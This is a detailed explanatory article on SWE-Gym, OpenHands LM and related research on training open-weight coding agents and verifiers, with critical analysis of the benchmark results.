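# Graham Neubig's work on training open coding agents: SWE-Gym and OpenHands LM

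## Why were open coding agents hard to train, and what does SWE-Gym supply?

SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, is a set of 2,438 real programming tasks for training language models to repair software. OpenHands LM, released in March 2025, is a language model that grew out of the same approach. Both are meant to make open-weight models as good at software work as closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, as far as its licence allows. The public can use a closed model only through its owner's service.

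Graham Neubig is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief scientist at All Hands AI, according to *Graham Neubig*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences. The company released OpenHands LM and is now named OpenHands after its main product, an open-source coding agent. Academic and industrial researchers developed SWE-Gym together. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) lists Neubig third of seven authors, after Jiayi Pan and Xingyao Wang, who contributed equally.

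### One issue, from report to tested patch

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, running commands, reading the results and editing files until it signals that the task is done. One example of such a task is fixing a small bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user opened an issue (a public problem report on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code) about the function `kernS`, which crashed when given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The crash occurred because the code used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value.

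The agent starts with the text of the issue and a copy of the codebase from before the repair. A sensible first step would be to run the user's example and reproduce the crash. The agent might then search the code for `kernS`, open the file, find the path on which `kern` never receives a value, change a few lines and run the example again. The record of every command and its result is called a trajectory. The attempt is judged by its final patch, the list of lines added and removed.

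Someone had already fixed this bug through a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept or reject), which included a test that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The agent never sees this test. The grader applies the agent's patch, then runs the test along with older tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it. If they all pass, the agent has resolved the issue. The example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), where reviewers marked it as a well-made task because the report is clear and the test checks for exactly what the user wanted.

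In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of episode into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, installed without errors and made at least one failing test pass. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 of them. Claude 2, the best model they tried in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

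Most later work reports the resolve rate, the share of tasks resolved, on one of two subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that professional developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI has since stopped publishing Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the human fix or details of the issue text for some tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks it audited had serious flaws. These problems matter less when comparing one model before and after training, which is the main use of the benchmark in the SWE-Gym experiments.

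### An open scaffold around a closed model

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, a program that writes its prompts, supplies its tools and turns its text into actions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one such scaffold, OpenHands, in *OpenHands*. It starts a sealed-off container for each task, with a command line, a Python session and a web browser. It runs each command the model writes, adds the output to a history of actions and results, and passes that history back to the model for the next step. The code has a permissive MIT licence, so companies can use it too.

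An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one version of the OpenHands agent resolved 7% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o mini, 22% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on the same 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

By November 2024, the open scaffold was among the best available. *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) reported a 53% resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified and called the agent open source and reproducible. But the agent ran on Anthropic's newest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic could inspect or change the part that chose each action. When Pan and colleagues ran the same generation of the OpenHands agent with an open-weight model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, it resolved 7.0% of Verified. Better prompts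 were unlikely to close a 46-point gap, so someone would have to train the open model for this work, and very little suitable training material existed.

### What the training material has to contain

Plenty of code and bug reports with fixes were available, but a finished patch shows only which lines changed. It leaves out the searching, failed attempts and test runs that led the developer to the fix, and an agent has to learn those steps.

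To obtain examples of the steps, researchers can let a model attempt a task and record its trajectory. This requires an executable environment, a copy of the codebase with its dependencies (the other packages it needs) installed, because without one the agent's commands return only errors. Researchers also need tests to tell good attempts from bad, since most attempts fail and a model trained on all of them would learn the failures too. With tasks, environments and tests in one package, a team can sample many attempts, keep those that pass and train a model to imitate them, a method known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues used this method to raise their open model's resolve rate considerably with only 491 successful trajectories.

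An earlier attempt trained models on issues and their fixes, without the steps in between. Jimenez and colleagues collected some 19,000 issues from 37 projects outside SWE-bench. To get that many, they dropped the requirement that a pull request include tests. They then trained two versions of Meta's CodeLlama to write the patch directly from the issue and the relevant files. The models resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench when a search tool picked the files. CodeLlama was weak by later standards and could not run any code, so the failure can't be attributed entirely to the data.

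Lingma SWE-GPT, a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2024, shows that a team can train a decent agent without running tests, given a large model and, in this case, 90,000 pull requests. Its developers filtered the training trajectories by comparing each patch, and the places it edited, with the human fix. The model resolved about 30% of SWE-bench Verified in Pan and colleagues' comparison. However, this kind of filtering discards correct repairs that differ from the human fix.

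Pan and colleagues compared the earlier datasets. CodeFeedback, APPS, HumanEval and MBPP consist of self-contained coding problems rather than tasks in a codebase with thousands of files. R2E uses whole codebases, but it is small and its instructions are synthetic.

| Dataset | Tasks in total | Tasks for training | Whole codebase | Can be run | Instructions from human developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
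| CodeFeedback | 66,383 | 66,383 | no | no | yes |
| APPS | 10,000 | 5,000 | no | yes | yes |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| MBPP | 974 | 374 | no | yes | yes |
| R2E | 246 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| SWE-bench, training part | 19,008 | 19,008 | yes | no | yes |
| SWE-bench, test part | 2,294 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 2,438 | yes | yes | yes |

As the two SWE-bench rows show, the benchmark's 19,008 training tasks had no environments and no success signal. Its 2,294 test tasks had both, but training on them would have made SWE-bench scores unreliable for comparing agents.

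### How the team built it

Pan and colleagues first searched GitHub for Python repositories, which hold a project's code and its full history. They looked for repositories created before July 2022 with more than 500 stars, at least 300 lines of code, more than 500 pull requests and more than 100 contributors, and found 358. They excluded the projects that SWE-bench uses so that none of the benchmark's material could leak into the training data.

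The team then used SWE-bench's extraction script to turn the history of those repositories into 64,689 tasks, each with an issue, a snapshot of the code from that time, the human fix and a set of tests. They released this collection too, as SWE-Gym Raw. It is over three times the size of SWE-bench's training split. As with that split, none of the tasks come ready to run, and nobody has checked whether the tests pass correct fixes and fail incorrect ones.

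Making tasks runnable was the laborious part, and the team did it only for 11 repositories with many tasks each. An old snapshot of a Python project often won't install today, because projects declare their dependencies in different ways and newer releases of those dependencies break older code. The team first used configuration files or release tags to identify which version of the project each task belonged to, so that tasks from the same version could share the setup work. They then configured the dependencies by hand, using the requirement files, automated-test scripts and documentation from the time the user filed the issue.

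In the last step, a script ran each task's tests on the original code and again with the human fix applied, and kept the task only if the fix made more tests pass. This left 2,438 tasks. The check proves that the tests respond to a correct fix, but not that they would accept every correct fix. SWE-bench's tasks had gone through much the same validation, and when OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 of them, the reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution. In training, such errors cause some good trajectories to be discarded. Tests that accept wrong fixes would be worse, because the model would then learn from those fixes.

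All this took the SWE-Gym team about 200 hours of their own work and 10,000 CPU core hours. The team spent roughly five minutes on each surviving task, a rate that would take too long for all 64,689. The environments are stored as Docker images (frozen copies of a system with everything installed) and fill 6 terabytes. They are also slow to use. In *Evaluation of LLMs as Coding Agents on SWE-Bench (at 30x Speed!)*, Neubig and Wang write that a single attempt at a SWE-bench Lite task can take up to ten minutes, or two days for the 300 tasks one after another. The SWE-Gym team relied on Neubig and Wang's system to run many environments in parallel. For quicker experiments, researchers can use SWE-Gym Lite, a set of 230 easier tasks that each require changes to only one file.

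### How hard and how varied the tasks are

The human-written fixes in SWE-Gym edit an average of 69.8 lines across 2.5 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench. The codebases in the two datasets have about the same number of lines. Pan and colleagues conclude that SWE-Gym's tasks are harder on average, and models do score lower on them. In one of their runs, GPT-4o in OpenHands solved 8.3% of SWE-Gym Lite. Wang and colleagues had measured 22% for it on SWE-bench Lite, though with earlier releases of both the model and the agent. Pan and colleagues say part of the difference may come from models and scaffolds being fitted too closely to SWE-bench.

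SWE-Gym is weaker on variety. Every task is in Python and comes from an issue that was closed with a pull request, which leaves out design work, long refactoring and any exchange with a user. Nearly a third of the tasks come from the data-analysis library pandas, and about 1% from the plotting library bokeh. The SWE-Gym paper names the small range of repositories, task types and languages as the dataset's main limitation. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing training sets for covering 11 or fewer repositories and for requiring hundreds of hours of human labour and terabytes of environments, all of which is true of SWE-Gym.

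### The automatic alternative

Researchers at the cloud company Nebius were working on the same problem at the same time, but they automated the setup instead of doing it by hand. In *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, they describe starting with about 38,000 Python repositories and filtering the pull requests down to about 110,000 candidate tasks. For every candidate, they ran the same script, which installed Python 3.8, a list of common packages, and any dependencies the project declared in the usual files. If the installation or the tests broke, they discarded the task. About one candidate in 17 survived, leaving 6,411 tasks by their count (Pan and colleagues give 6,415), or 2.6 times as many as in SWE-Gym.

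Pan and colleagues object that this selects against projects with complicated dependencies. The codebase sizes are consistent with that, averaging about 15,000 lines in the Nebius set and about 340,000 in SWE-Gym. The script can't be the only cause, because Nebius also drew on a far broader range of repositories, most of them presumably small. Nebius concedes that its script misses some kinds of projects, such as those that fail to declare their dependencies, need an older version of Python, or mix server code with a web interface. The fixes are of similar size, 56 edited lines on average, so the Nebius tasks are easier mainly because the agent doesn't have to navigate a large codebase. It is hard to tell from these figures which set is better for training, because neither group trained the same model on both.

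Automation has replaced manual work in building training tasks. Nebius' *Meet SWE-rebench-V2* presents a later set of more than 32,000 runnable tasks in 20 programming languages, built by a pipeline with no manual setup. But *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) still treats the scarcity of good training data as the fundamental constraint on coding agents.

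## What did training on SWE-Gym achieve, and where did it fail?

Pan and colleagues successfully used SWE-Gym to train agents that attempt tasks and a verifier that picks the best of several attempts. They had much less success improving a model by training it on its own attempts.

### Learning from 491 successful attempts

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the team ran two stronger closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-Gym tasks inside OpenHands and trained the weaker model to imitate their successful attempts. Roughly 6,000 attempts yielded the 491 successful trajectories, 424 from GPT-4o and 67 from Claude, averaging about 19 turns each.

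Training then adjusts the student model's parameters to make the teacher's next action more likely, given the issue and everything that has happened so far. The training data contains only successful attempts and doesn't indicate which of their steps mattered, so the student learns to imitate the unnecessary steps too.

Most of the training trajectories came from GPT-4o, the weaker of the two teacher models. In one pass over the 230 easier tasks of SWE-Gym Lite, under the same settings, Claude solved 67 and GPT-4o solved 19. But Claude made only that one pass, while GPT-4o attempted the easier tasks many times and the full set twice. The successful trajectories cover only 294 of the 2,438 tasks. Almost a third come from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, and only 70 come from pandas, the largest source of tasks.

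The models trained were the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder (7B, 14B and 32B). All figures in the table are percentages, measured before and after training.

| Model | Resolved, Lite | Resolved, Verified | Stuck in a loop, Verified | No code edited, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.0 → 10.0 | 1.8 → 10.6 | 39.6 → 21.0 | 45.8 → 33.8 |
| 14B | 2.7 → 12.7 | 4.0 → 16.4 | 32.1 → 21.3 | 44.9 → 14.5 |
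| 32B | 3.0 → 15.3 | 7.0 → 20.6 | 29.4 → 23.8 | 9.5 → 13.8 |

The paper's abstract reports resolve rate gains of up to 19 percentage points, but the largest gain in its results is 13.6 points, for the 32B model on SWE-Bench Verified. The only change close to 19 points is the drop in how often the 7B model gets stuck in loops.

Open-weight models at the time often got stuck in loops, defined here as repeating the same action three times in a row. Training reduced the share of attempts that got stuck in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 32B model on Lite, where the share rose slightly, from 16.7% to 18.1%.

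The 32B model improved mainly because its edits got better. On Verified, about 8% of the attempts that edited any code resolved the issue before training, and about 24% did afterwards. Fewer loops can't account for most of the improvement, since the model's loop rate there fell by less than six points and it left the code untouched more often than before.

It is less clear how much of the improvement was new skill at repairing software. The team also tried MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed workflow instead of leaving it to plan for itself. There the 32B model resolved 19.0% of Lite without any training, more than the trained model resolved in OpenHands (15.3%). So the original model could already fix a fair number of these bugs when the scaffold organised the work. Much of what it learned from the 491 trajectories was probably how to organise the work itself in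 an open-ended scaffold. That is still useful, since a fixed workflow may not suit other kinds of task, but it is a smaller achievement than the jump from 3.0% suggests.

### Learning from its own successes

Pan and colleagues tested whether a model could improve by learning from its own successful attempts, which would remove the need for a teacher. They had the trained 32B model attempt every SWE-Gym task six times, which produced 868 successes. They added these to the 491 teacher trajectories and trained the original 32B model again on both sets. The resulting model resolved 8.7% of Lite tasks (about 26), down from 15.3% (about 46) for the model trained only on the teacher trajectories.

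The team did not establish why, but suggested that a stronger starting model might help, or a more advanced method such as proximal policy optimisation. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new attempts and training adjusts its behaviour according to their scores. Later work supports the second suggestion. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports about 39% on Verified for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, double the score of an agent trained by rejection sampling.

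Another likely cause is that passing the tests is a weak filter. An attempt can pass after a string of malformed commands and edits to the wrong file, and a model trained on it learns those too. Nebius, a cloud company that built its own training set, had this problem when it trained models over several rounds on attempts by open-weight models, including earlier versions of its own, and mistakes accumulated from one round to the next. It responded by removing attempts with syntax errors, failed steps or loops, and by keeping at most the 30 shortest solutions to each task. It also added the openings of some failed attempts, up to the point where the agent had found the right file or reproduced the bug. These changes raised the resolve rate from 48% to 60% in one of its tests. The final agent scored 19.2% on 50 tasks from Verified, against 14.8% for the Qwen model it started from. This modest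 gain shows that training on open models' own successes need not make a model worse.

Pan and colleagues got slightly better results with MoatlessTools, where attempts are shorter and leave less room for error. In each round the model attempted every SWE-Gym Lite task 30 times, and the team trained it on the successes. On SWE-bench Lite the 7B model rose from 7.0% to 9.0% after one round and 10.0% after two. The 32B model went from 19.0% to 19.7%, a difference of two tasks out of 300, and then stopped improving. The team blamed the restricted scaffold and the training method. The two sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the team retrained all of the 7B model's parameters but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the 32B model.

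Repeated sampling also biases the data towards easy tasks. A model that gets 30 tries will solve an easy task many times and a hard one once or never. In one round, the 7B model's 172 successes came from only 36 tasks. The team therefore capped the number of successes each task could contribute, and preferred those that took the fewest turns.

| Successes allowed per task | Trajectories | 7B model's resolve rate on Lite |
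|---|---|---|
| none (no training) | 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| no limit | 172 | 9.3% |

A cap of two trajectories per task did best, but it beat no cap by only about one task, and the dip at three also looks like noise. The firmer result is that 62 trajectories worked about as well as 172, so the extra repeats added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues later saw the same bias in their much larger SWE-smith data and allowed at most three trajectories per task. They also trained models on easier and harder sets of tasks, with 500 trajectories each, and found no clear relation between difficulty and performance. Easy tasks seem to do harm only when the same ones are repeated.

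### Choosing among several attempts

An agent that fails at a task may succeed on another try, but this only helps if the successful attempt can be identified without the hidden tests. Pan and colleagues trained a verifier to do this, again starting from the 32B Qwen2.5-Coder.

The verifier takes a whole trajectory as input, made up of the issue, every command and its output, and every edit. It is trained to answer YES if the agent resolved the issue and NO if it didn't. The team trained it on 1,318 successful trajectories and 1,318 failed ones, as labeled by SWE-Gym's tests. Of the successes, 443 came from the closed teachers and 875 from the trained 32B agent. The equal split matters because most real attempts fail, so a verifier trained on the natural proportions could do well by nearly always answering NO.

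A bare YES or NO wouldn't be enough to rank 16 attempts, so the team used the probabilities behind the answer. If l_y and l_n are the logarithms of the probabilities that the verifier's next token is YES or NO, the score is

r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n))

Suppose the verifier gives YES a probability of 0.30 and NO a probability of 0.10 for one attempt, with the remaining 0.60 on other tokens. Taking exponentials undoes the logarithms, so r = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The formula uses only the YES and NO probabilities. The system computes r for each attempt and submits the patch with the highest score.

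Two measures show how well this works. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts resolves, which is what a perfect verifier would achieve. Best@k is the share resolved by the attempt that the actual verifier picks. These are the results for the trained 32B agent on Verified:

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k | Best@k | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% | – |
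| 8 | 37.8% | 29.8% | 53% |
| 16 | 42.8% | 32.0% | 51% |

With 16 attempts per task, the verifier added 11.4 points to the single-attempt score, about half of the 22.2 that a perfect verifier would have added. The agent produced a correct patch for 214 of the 500 tasks, and the verifier picked a correct one for 160. For the remaining 54 of those 214, the system submitted an incorrect patch even though it had generated a correct one. Going from 8 attempts to 16 doubled the cost and added only 2.2 points.

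Training data made a large difference to the verifier. In a separate comparison, Pan and colleagues retrained all its parameters on different mixtures and measured Best@8. Combining trajectories from the agent and its teachers, GPT-4o and Claude, gave a score of about 27%. Agent trajectories alone gave a smaller improvement, and the score levelled off around 22% with teacher trajectories alone, barely above a single attempt. A likely reason is that the verifier has to judge the 32B agent, whose mistakes probably differ from those of GPT-4o and Claude. The agent's own successes helped train the verifier, even though training the agent to imitate them had made it worse. Surprisingly, LoRA produced a better verifier (29.8%) than retraining every parameter (27.2%), perhaps because it reduces overfitting on such a small dataset.

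A verifier also helped in MoatlessTools. With eight attempts per task, the 32B agent's score on Lite rose from 19.7% to 26.3% and the 7B agent's from 10.0% to 13.3%, although the 7B verifier stopped improving after four attempts. Of the paper's two headline scores, the 32.0% on Verified came from OpenHands and the 26% on Lite came from MoatlessTools.

Later teams kept the idea but changed the design after *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the output of this type of verifier can depend on the agent's stated thoughts rather than the patch.

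### Two larger systems

Pan and colleagues described 32.0% as the best result yet for an agent with publicly available weights. The previous best, the 72-billion-parameter Lingma SWE-GPT, resolved 30.2% of Verified and 22.0% of Lite with only one run per task, according to Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) in *Lingma SWE-GPT*. The SWE-Gym agent's single-attempt score was much lower, at 20.6%.

But Lingma also started much higher. Its base model, a general-purpose Qwen model, already resolved 25.4% of Verified in the same scaffold after Ma and colleagues adjusted the prompts to suit it. Training added less than five points, a smaller improvement than SWE-Gym's, though Lingma was still the better single-attempt agent. Its scaffold, like MoatlessTools, takes the model through fixed stages (study the codebase, locate the fault, write the patch), so this is another case of an untrained model doing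 fairly well with a workflow to follow.

Nebius' system scored higher than either, with 40.6% on Verified. Pan and colleagues point out that it used a 72-billion-parameter model and 80,036 trajectories, and that its weights were not public. But only 13,389 of those trajectories were successful, and Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* reports training the agent on about 2,700 after filtering. Judging by its 19.2% on the 50-task sample, that agent was no better than SWE-Gym's.

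The difference came from search. Nebius trained a second model, called a critic, on 8,300 successful and 12,700 failed trajectories. Like the SWE-Gym verifier, the critic ranks finished attempts, but it also guides the agent during an attempt. At each step the agent proposes several actions and carries out the one the critic rates most likely to lead to success. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) measured the contributions separately on the 50 tasks. The agent scored 22.8% when allowed to start again after attempts that ended without a submission. It scored 32.4% when the critic chose among proposed actions, 37.6% when the critic instead chose among ten finished attempts, and 44.1% when the critic did both.

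The gap between 32.0% and 40.6% is weak evidence of which team had the better training tasks, because Nebius used a larger critic, trained it on about eight times as many trajectories, and applied it at every step.

### Was computing power really the limit?

Pan and colleagues say on the project's web page that computing power, not the size of SWE-Gym, limited their results. If so, anyone with more computing power could train a better agent on the same 2,438 tasks.

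The SWE-Gym team trained models on a quarter, a half and all of the 491 trajectories, and the resolve rate was still rising at the full amount, most clearly for the 32B model. The team then kept one trajectory per task, which left 294, and sampled a quarter or a half of them in two ways. One sample was drawn at random from all 11 repositories, while the other took repositories in alphabetical order, so its first quarter came from only four. The results were similar, though the four-repository set did somewhat better at a quarter of the data. The team concluded that variety was not yet a bottleneck.

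The rising curve is good evidence that more trajectories would help. The conclusion about variety is much weaker, because the experiment only compares four or six repositories with 11, uses at most 147 trajectories, and has scores that are uncertain by about two points. It also doesn't show what would happen with a hundred repositories. Yang and colleagues tested this by drawing 700 trajectories from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Performance rose with each step, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repositories.

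Several teams have since trained the same 32B model on more data. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) expanded the data the most, using an automated pipeline that covered 2,531 repositories. The table gives single-attempt scores on Verified.

| Team | Successful trajectories | Repositories in the dataset | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 491 | 11 | 20.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | 400 | 10 | 28.0% |
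| Yang and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 28.2% |
| Jain and colleagues | 3,321 | 10 | 34.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,016 | 128 | 40.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8,209 | 2,531 | 38.0% |

The scaffolds differ, so small gaps between scores mean little, but models trained on the larger sets all did much better, as Pan and colleagues had predicted. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign of performance levelling off at 8,209 trajectories. Jain and colleagues, however, found diminishing returns, and their 14B model's performance began to level off at about 800 trajectories.

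Neither computing power nor the number of repositories can explain the second row, where Jain and colleagues got 28.0% with fewer trajectories than SWE-Gym and one fewer repository. One obvious difference is the teacher model. All of their trajectories came from the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that supplied only 67 of SWE-Gym's 491. Yang and colleagues also relied mostly on Claude for their 500 trajectories. The SWE-Gym team may have lost several points by relying on GPT-4o, but nobody has isolated the teacher's effect, and Jain and colleagues also used a simpler version of the OpenHands scaffold.

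In a sense, that was also a matter of budget. The team estimated that an attempt with a leading model usually cost a dollar or more, so running Claude once on every SWE-Gym task would have cost at least $2,400.

The basic method could still produce much better results. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025) describes the same kind of training on 32,161 successful trajectories from 1,823 repositories, all produced by an open-weight teacher. After training, a newer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solved 50.3% of 484 of the Verified tasks, up from 25.7%, with one attempt at each and no verifier.

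## What was OpenHands LM, and how far does this kind of training carry?

All Hands AI released OpenHands LM 32B on 31 March 2025. The company trained it from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, as the SWE-Gym team had done, using much the same method. It resolved 37.2% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Xingyao Wang's announcement, *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B*. DeepSeek V3 0324, an open-weight model about 20 times the size, with 671 billion parameters, scored 38.8%. The difference is eight tasks out of 500, too few to show which model was better.

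The company used OpenHands to generate the training data by having an existing agent attempt tasks from a range of open-source repositories, then trained Qwen to imitate the successful attempts. The finished model can take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Wang doesn't name the model behind that agent or say how many attempts were used for training, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement over SWE-Gym's 20.6%. SWE-smith's results with the same Qwen model suggest that a larger dataset could account for all of it.

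The procedure Wang describes for training OpenHands LM is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model learned only from successes that an existing agent had produced, not from the scores of its own new attempts. But Wang calls SWE-Gym an "RL-based framework", and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, also credits reinforcement learning on its *all-hands* page.

### What the 37.2% counts

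Wang measured the score with the company's "iterative evaluation protocol". Rozière, Neubig and colleagues (2025) explain the protocol in *Devstral*, their technical report on the 24-billion-parameter model of that name, which All Hands AI built with the French company Mistral AI shortly after OpenHands LM. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task. On the first, the model always picks its most likely next token, and on the other two it chooses with slight randomness. Later patches take precedence over earlier ones.

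Devstral resolved 43.0% of the tasks on the first attempt. The team reran 191 tasks once and 121 of them a second time, which raised the score to 46.8%. The first attempt had failed the hidden tests on 285 tasks, so the team clearly didn't retry every failure. They probably retried the attempts that had visibly broken down, such as the 38 that ended without a patch. This protocol is also much less lenient than Pass@3, which counts a task as resolved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. In a separate test, Pass@3 was 58.8%.

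If retries helped OpenHands LM as much as they helped Devstral, its single-attempt score would be about 33%. They may have helped it more, because it was prone to repeating itself. The number of steps allowed per attempt can matter more than retries. Devstral scored 36.8% with 30 steps and 46.8% with 50, and Wang doesn't give the limit for OpenHands LM. OpenHands LM was very probably better than the SWE-Gym agent, but not necessarily by the full 16.6 points.

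### Fitting the model on one graphics card

Wang wrote that the model could run on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Models normally store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), so 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB. To fit the model on the card, the user has to quantize it, or store each parameter less precisely. It still needs 32 GB at 8 bits, but only 16 GB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger. A 4-bit file of what appears to be a similar model, userxxx's *openhands-qwen-coder-32b-14b*, takes up 19.9 GB.

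The remaining 4 GB or so has to hold the model's working memory of the text it has read. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has 64 layers, and each layer stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 0.26 MB. That leaves room for roughly 15,000 tokens, while the full 128,000 would need about 34 GB. Users can compress this memory too, but a typical job would still barely fit. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single request in real OpenHands use averages 38,000 tokens, including everything the agent reads and writes.

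Wang also conceded that OpenHands LM was "somewhat sensitive to quantization" and might not reach its full performance at lower precision. The announcement has no score for a quantized version, so there is no evidence that the model could score 37.2% on a 3090. The company also released a 7-billion-parameter version that fits on a 3090 at full precision, but OpenHands' model card for it repeats the larger model's text and score and gives no result for the smaller one.

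Wang also said that the model sometimes repeated steps and might do less well on work other than GitHub issues. OpenHands LM was a research preview. When All Hands AI claimed first place on SWE-bench Verified 17 days later, its agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead.

### What came after version 0.1

Wang promised that the next releases would address these limits, but there is no sign of a second version. Months later, OpenHands' *Overview* of supported models still listed version 0.1, next to Devstral Small. The company now advises people who want a local model to start with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The quantized form needs a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, according to OpenHands' *Local LLMs* guide.

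Devstral is the closest thing to a successor to OpenHands LM. Wang and Neubig (2025) announced it in *Devstral* on 20 May 2025, seven weeks after OpenHands LM. The developers again ran an agent in SWE-Gym's environments with the OpenHands scaffold and used the tests to check its patches. They trained Mistral's model first on a larger, loosely filtered set of attempts, then only on attempts that passed the strictest filters.

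Next they had the trained model make new attempts and used policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, to improve it further. Devstral therefore got the kind of training that Wang's wording had suggested for OpenHands LM. The SWE-Gym team had suggested a similar method after its own attempt at self-improvement failed. Devstral's results are consistent with that suggestion, but Rozière and colleagues don't report a score from before the last stage, so how much that stage contributed is unknown.

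The developers refined the filtering for an updated version in July 2025 and added several made-up scaffolds to the training data to make the model depend less on OpenHands. Mistral has continued the series and reports 68.0% on Verified for Devstral Small 2, which is the same size as the original.

### A verifier for a stronger agent

SWE-Gym also helped an agent built on a closed model. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, April 2025) described a new verifier, which the company calls a critic. It raised the Claude-based agent's score on Verified from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five, or about 29 more tasks. Each doubling of attempts added about 2.5 points.

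The critic was another Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on attempts at SWE-Gym tasks. The earlier SWE-Gym verifier gave one judgment on a whole trajectory, whereas this one predicts a value at every step. The company ran the tests at the end of each attempt and set the final value to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It then worked backwards using

r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1)

where r_t is the value at step t. In a successful attempt of 50 steps, the last step gets 1, the one before it 0.99, and the first step 0.99^49, or about 0.61. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0.

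Wang argues that this helps the critic identify which actions contributed to the outcome. It can do so only by comparing many trajectories and finding that some situations lead to success more often than others, because within a single successful trajectory, a useless command gets almost the same value as the decisive edit after it. Values for each step are still useful. An agent could use them to choose its next action or notice that an attempt is going badly, and the company was experimenting with both uses.

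The 5.8-point gain can't be credited to the critic alone, because the system first discarded any patch that failed the project's existing tests or tests meant to reproduce the bug. Wang doesn't give separate results for the filtering and the critic. The experiment covered only Python issues of the kind found in SWE-Gym, although Wang expected that, with enough data, a trained critic could generalise to other software work.

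### Agents that can do more than fix issues

More than 70% of real prompts to coding agents concern tasks other than fixing issues, according to research cited in *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Neubig co-wrote. The paper compares versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on different datasets, on three kinds of work. In SWT-Bench, an agent writes tests for a reported issue, and in Commit-0, it builds a library. All figures are percentages.

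| Training data | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Play | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Play | 33.6 | 21.0 | 15.5 |

Training on SWE-Gym made the 32B model much worse at writing tests. R2E-Gym had a similar effect, and even SWE-smith, the best dataset for fixing issues, barely helped. This is probably because a model trained only on repairs learns to repair the code even when the user wants a test. SWE-Play, which includes training tasks for all three kinds of work, gave far better results on test writing.

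Hybrid-Gym has no training tasks of any of the three kinds. Xie and colleagues found that around 70% of an agent's actions go into reasoning, exploring the codebase and writing code, none of which requires a codebase that runs. They designed four tasks to practise these skills:

- find a function from a description and add a comment to it
- find the code responsible for an issue and write a plan for the fix there
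- find and mark everything that a given function calls
- rewrite a function after its body has been deleted

Only the last requires running code, and a short separate script is enough. The whole dataset uses two Docker images, compared with about 2,400 for SWE-Gym, so it avoids most of the manual work that limited SWE-Gym to 11 repositories.

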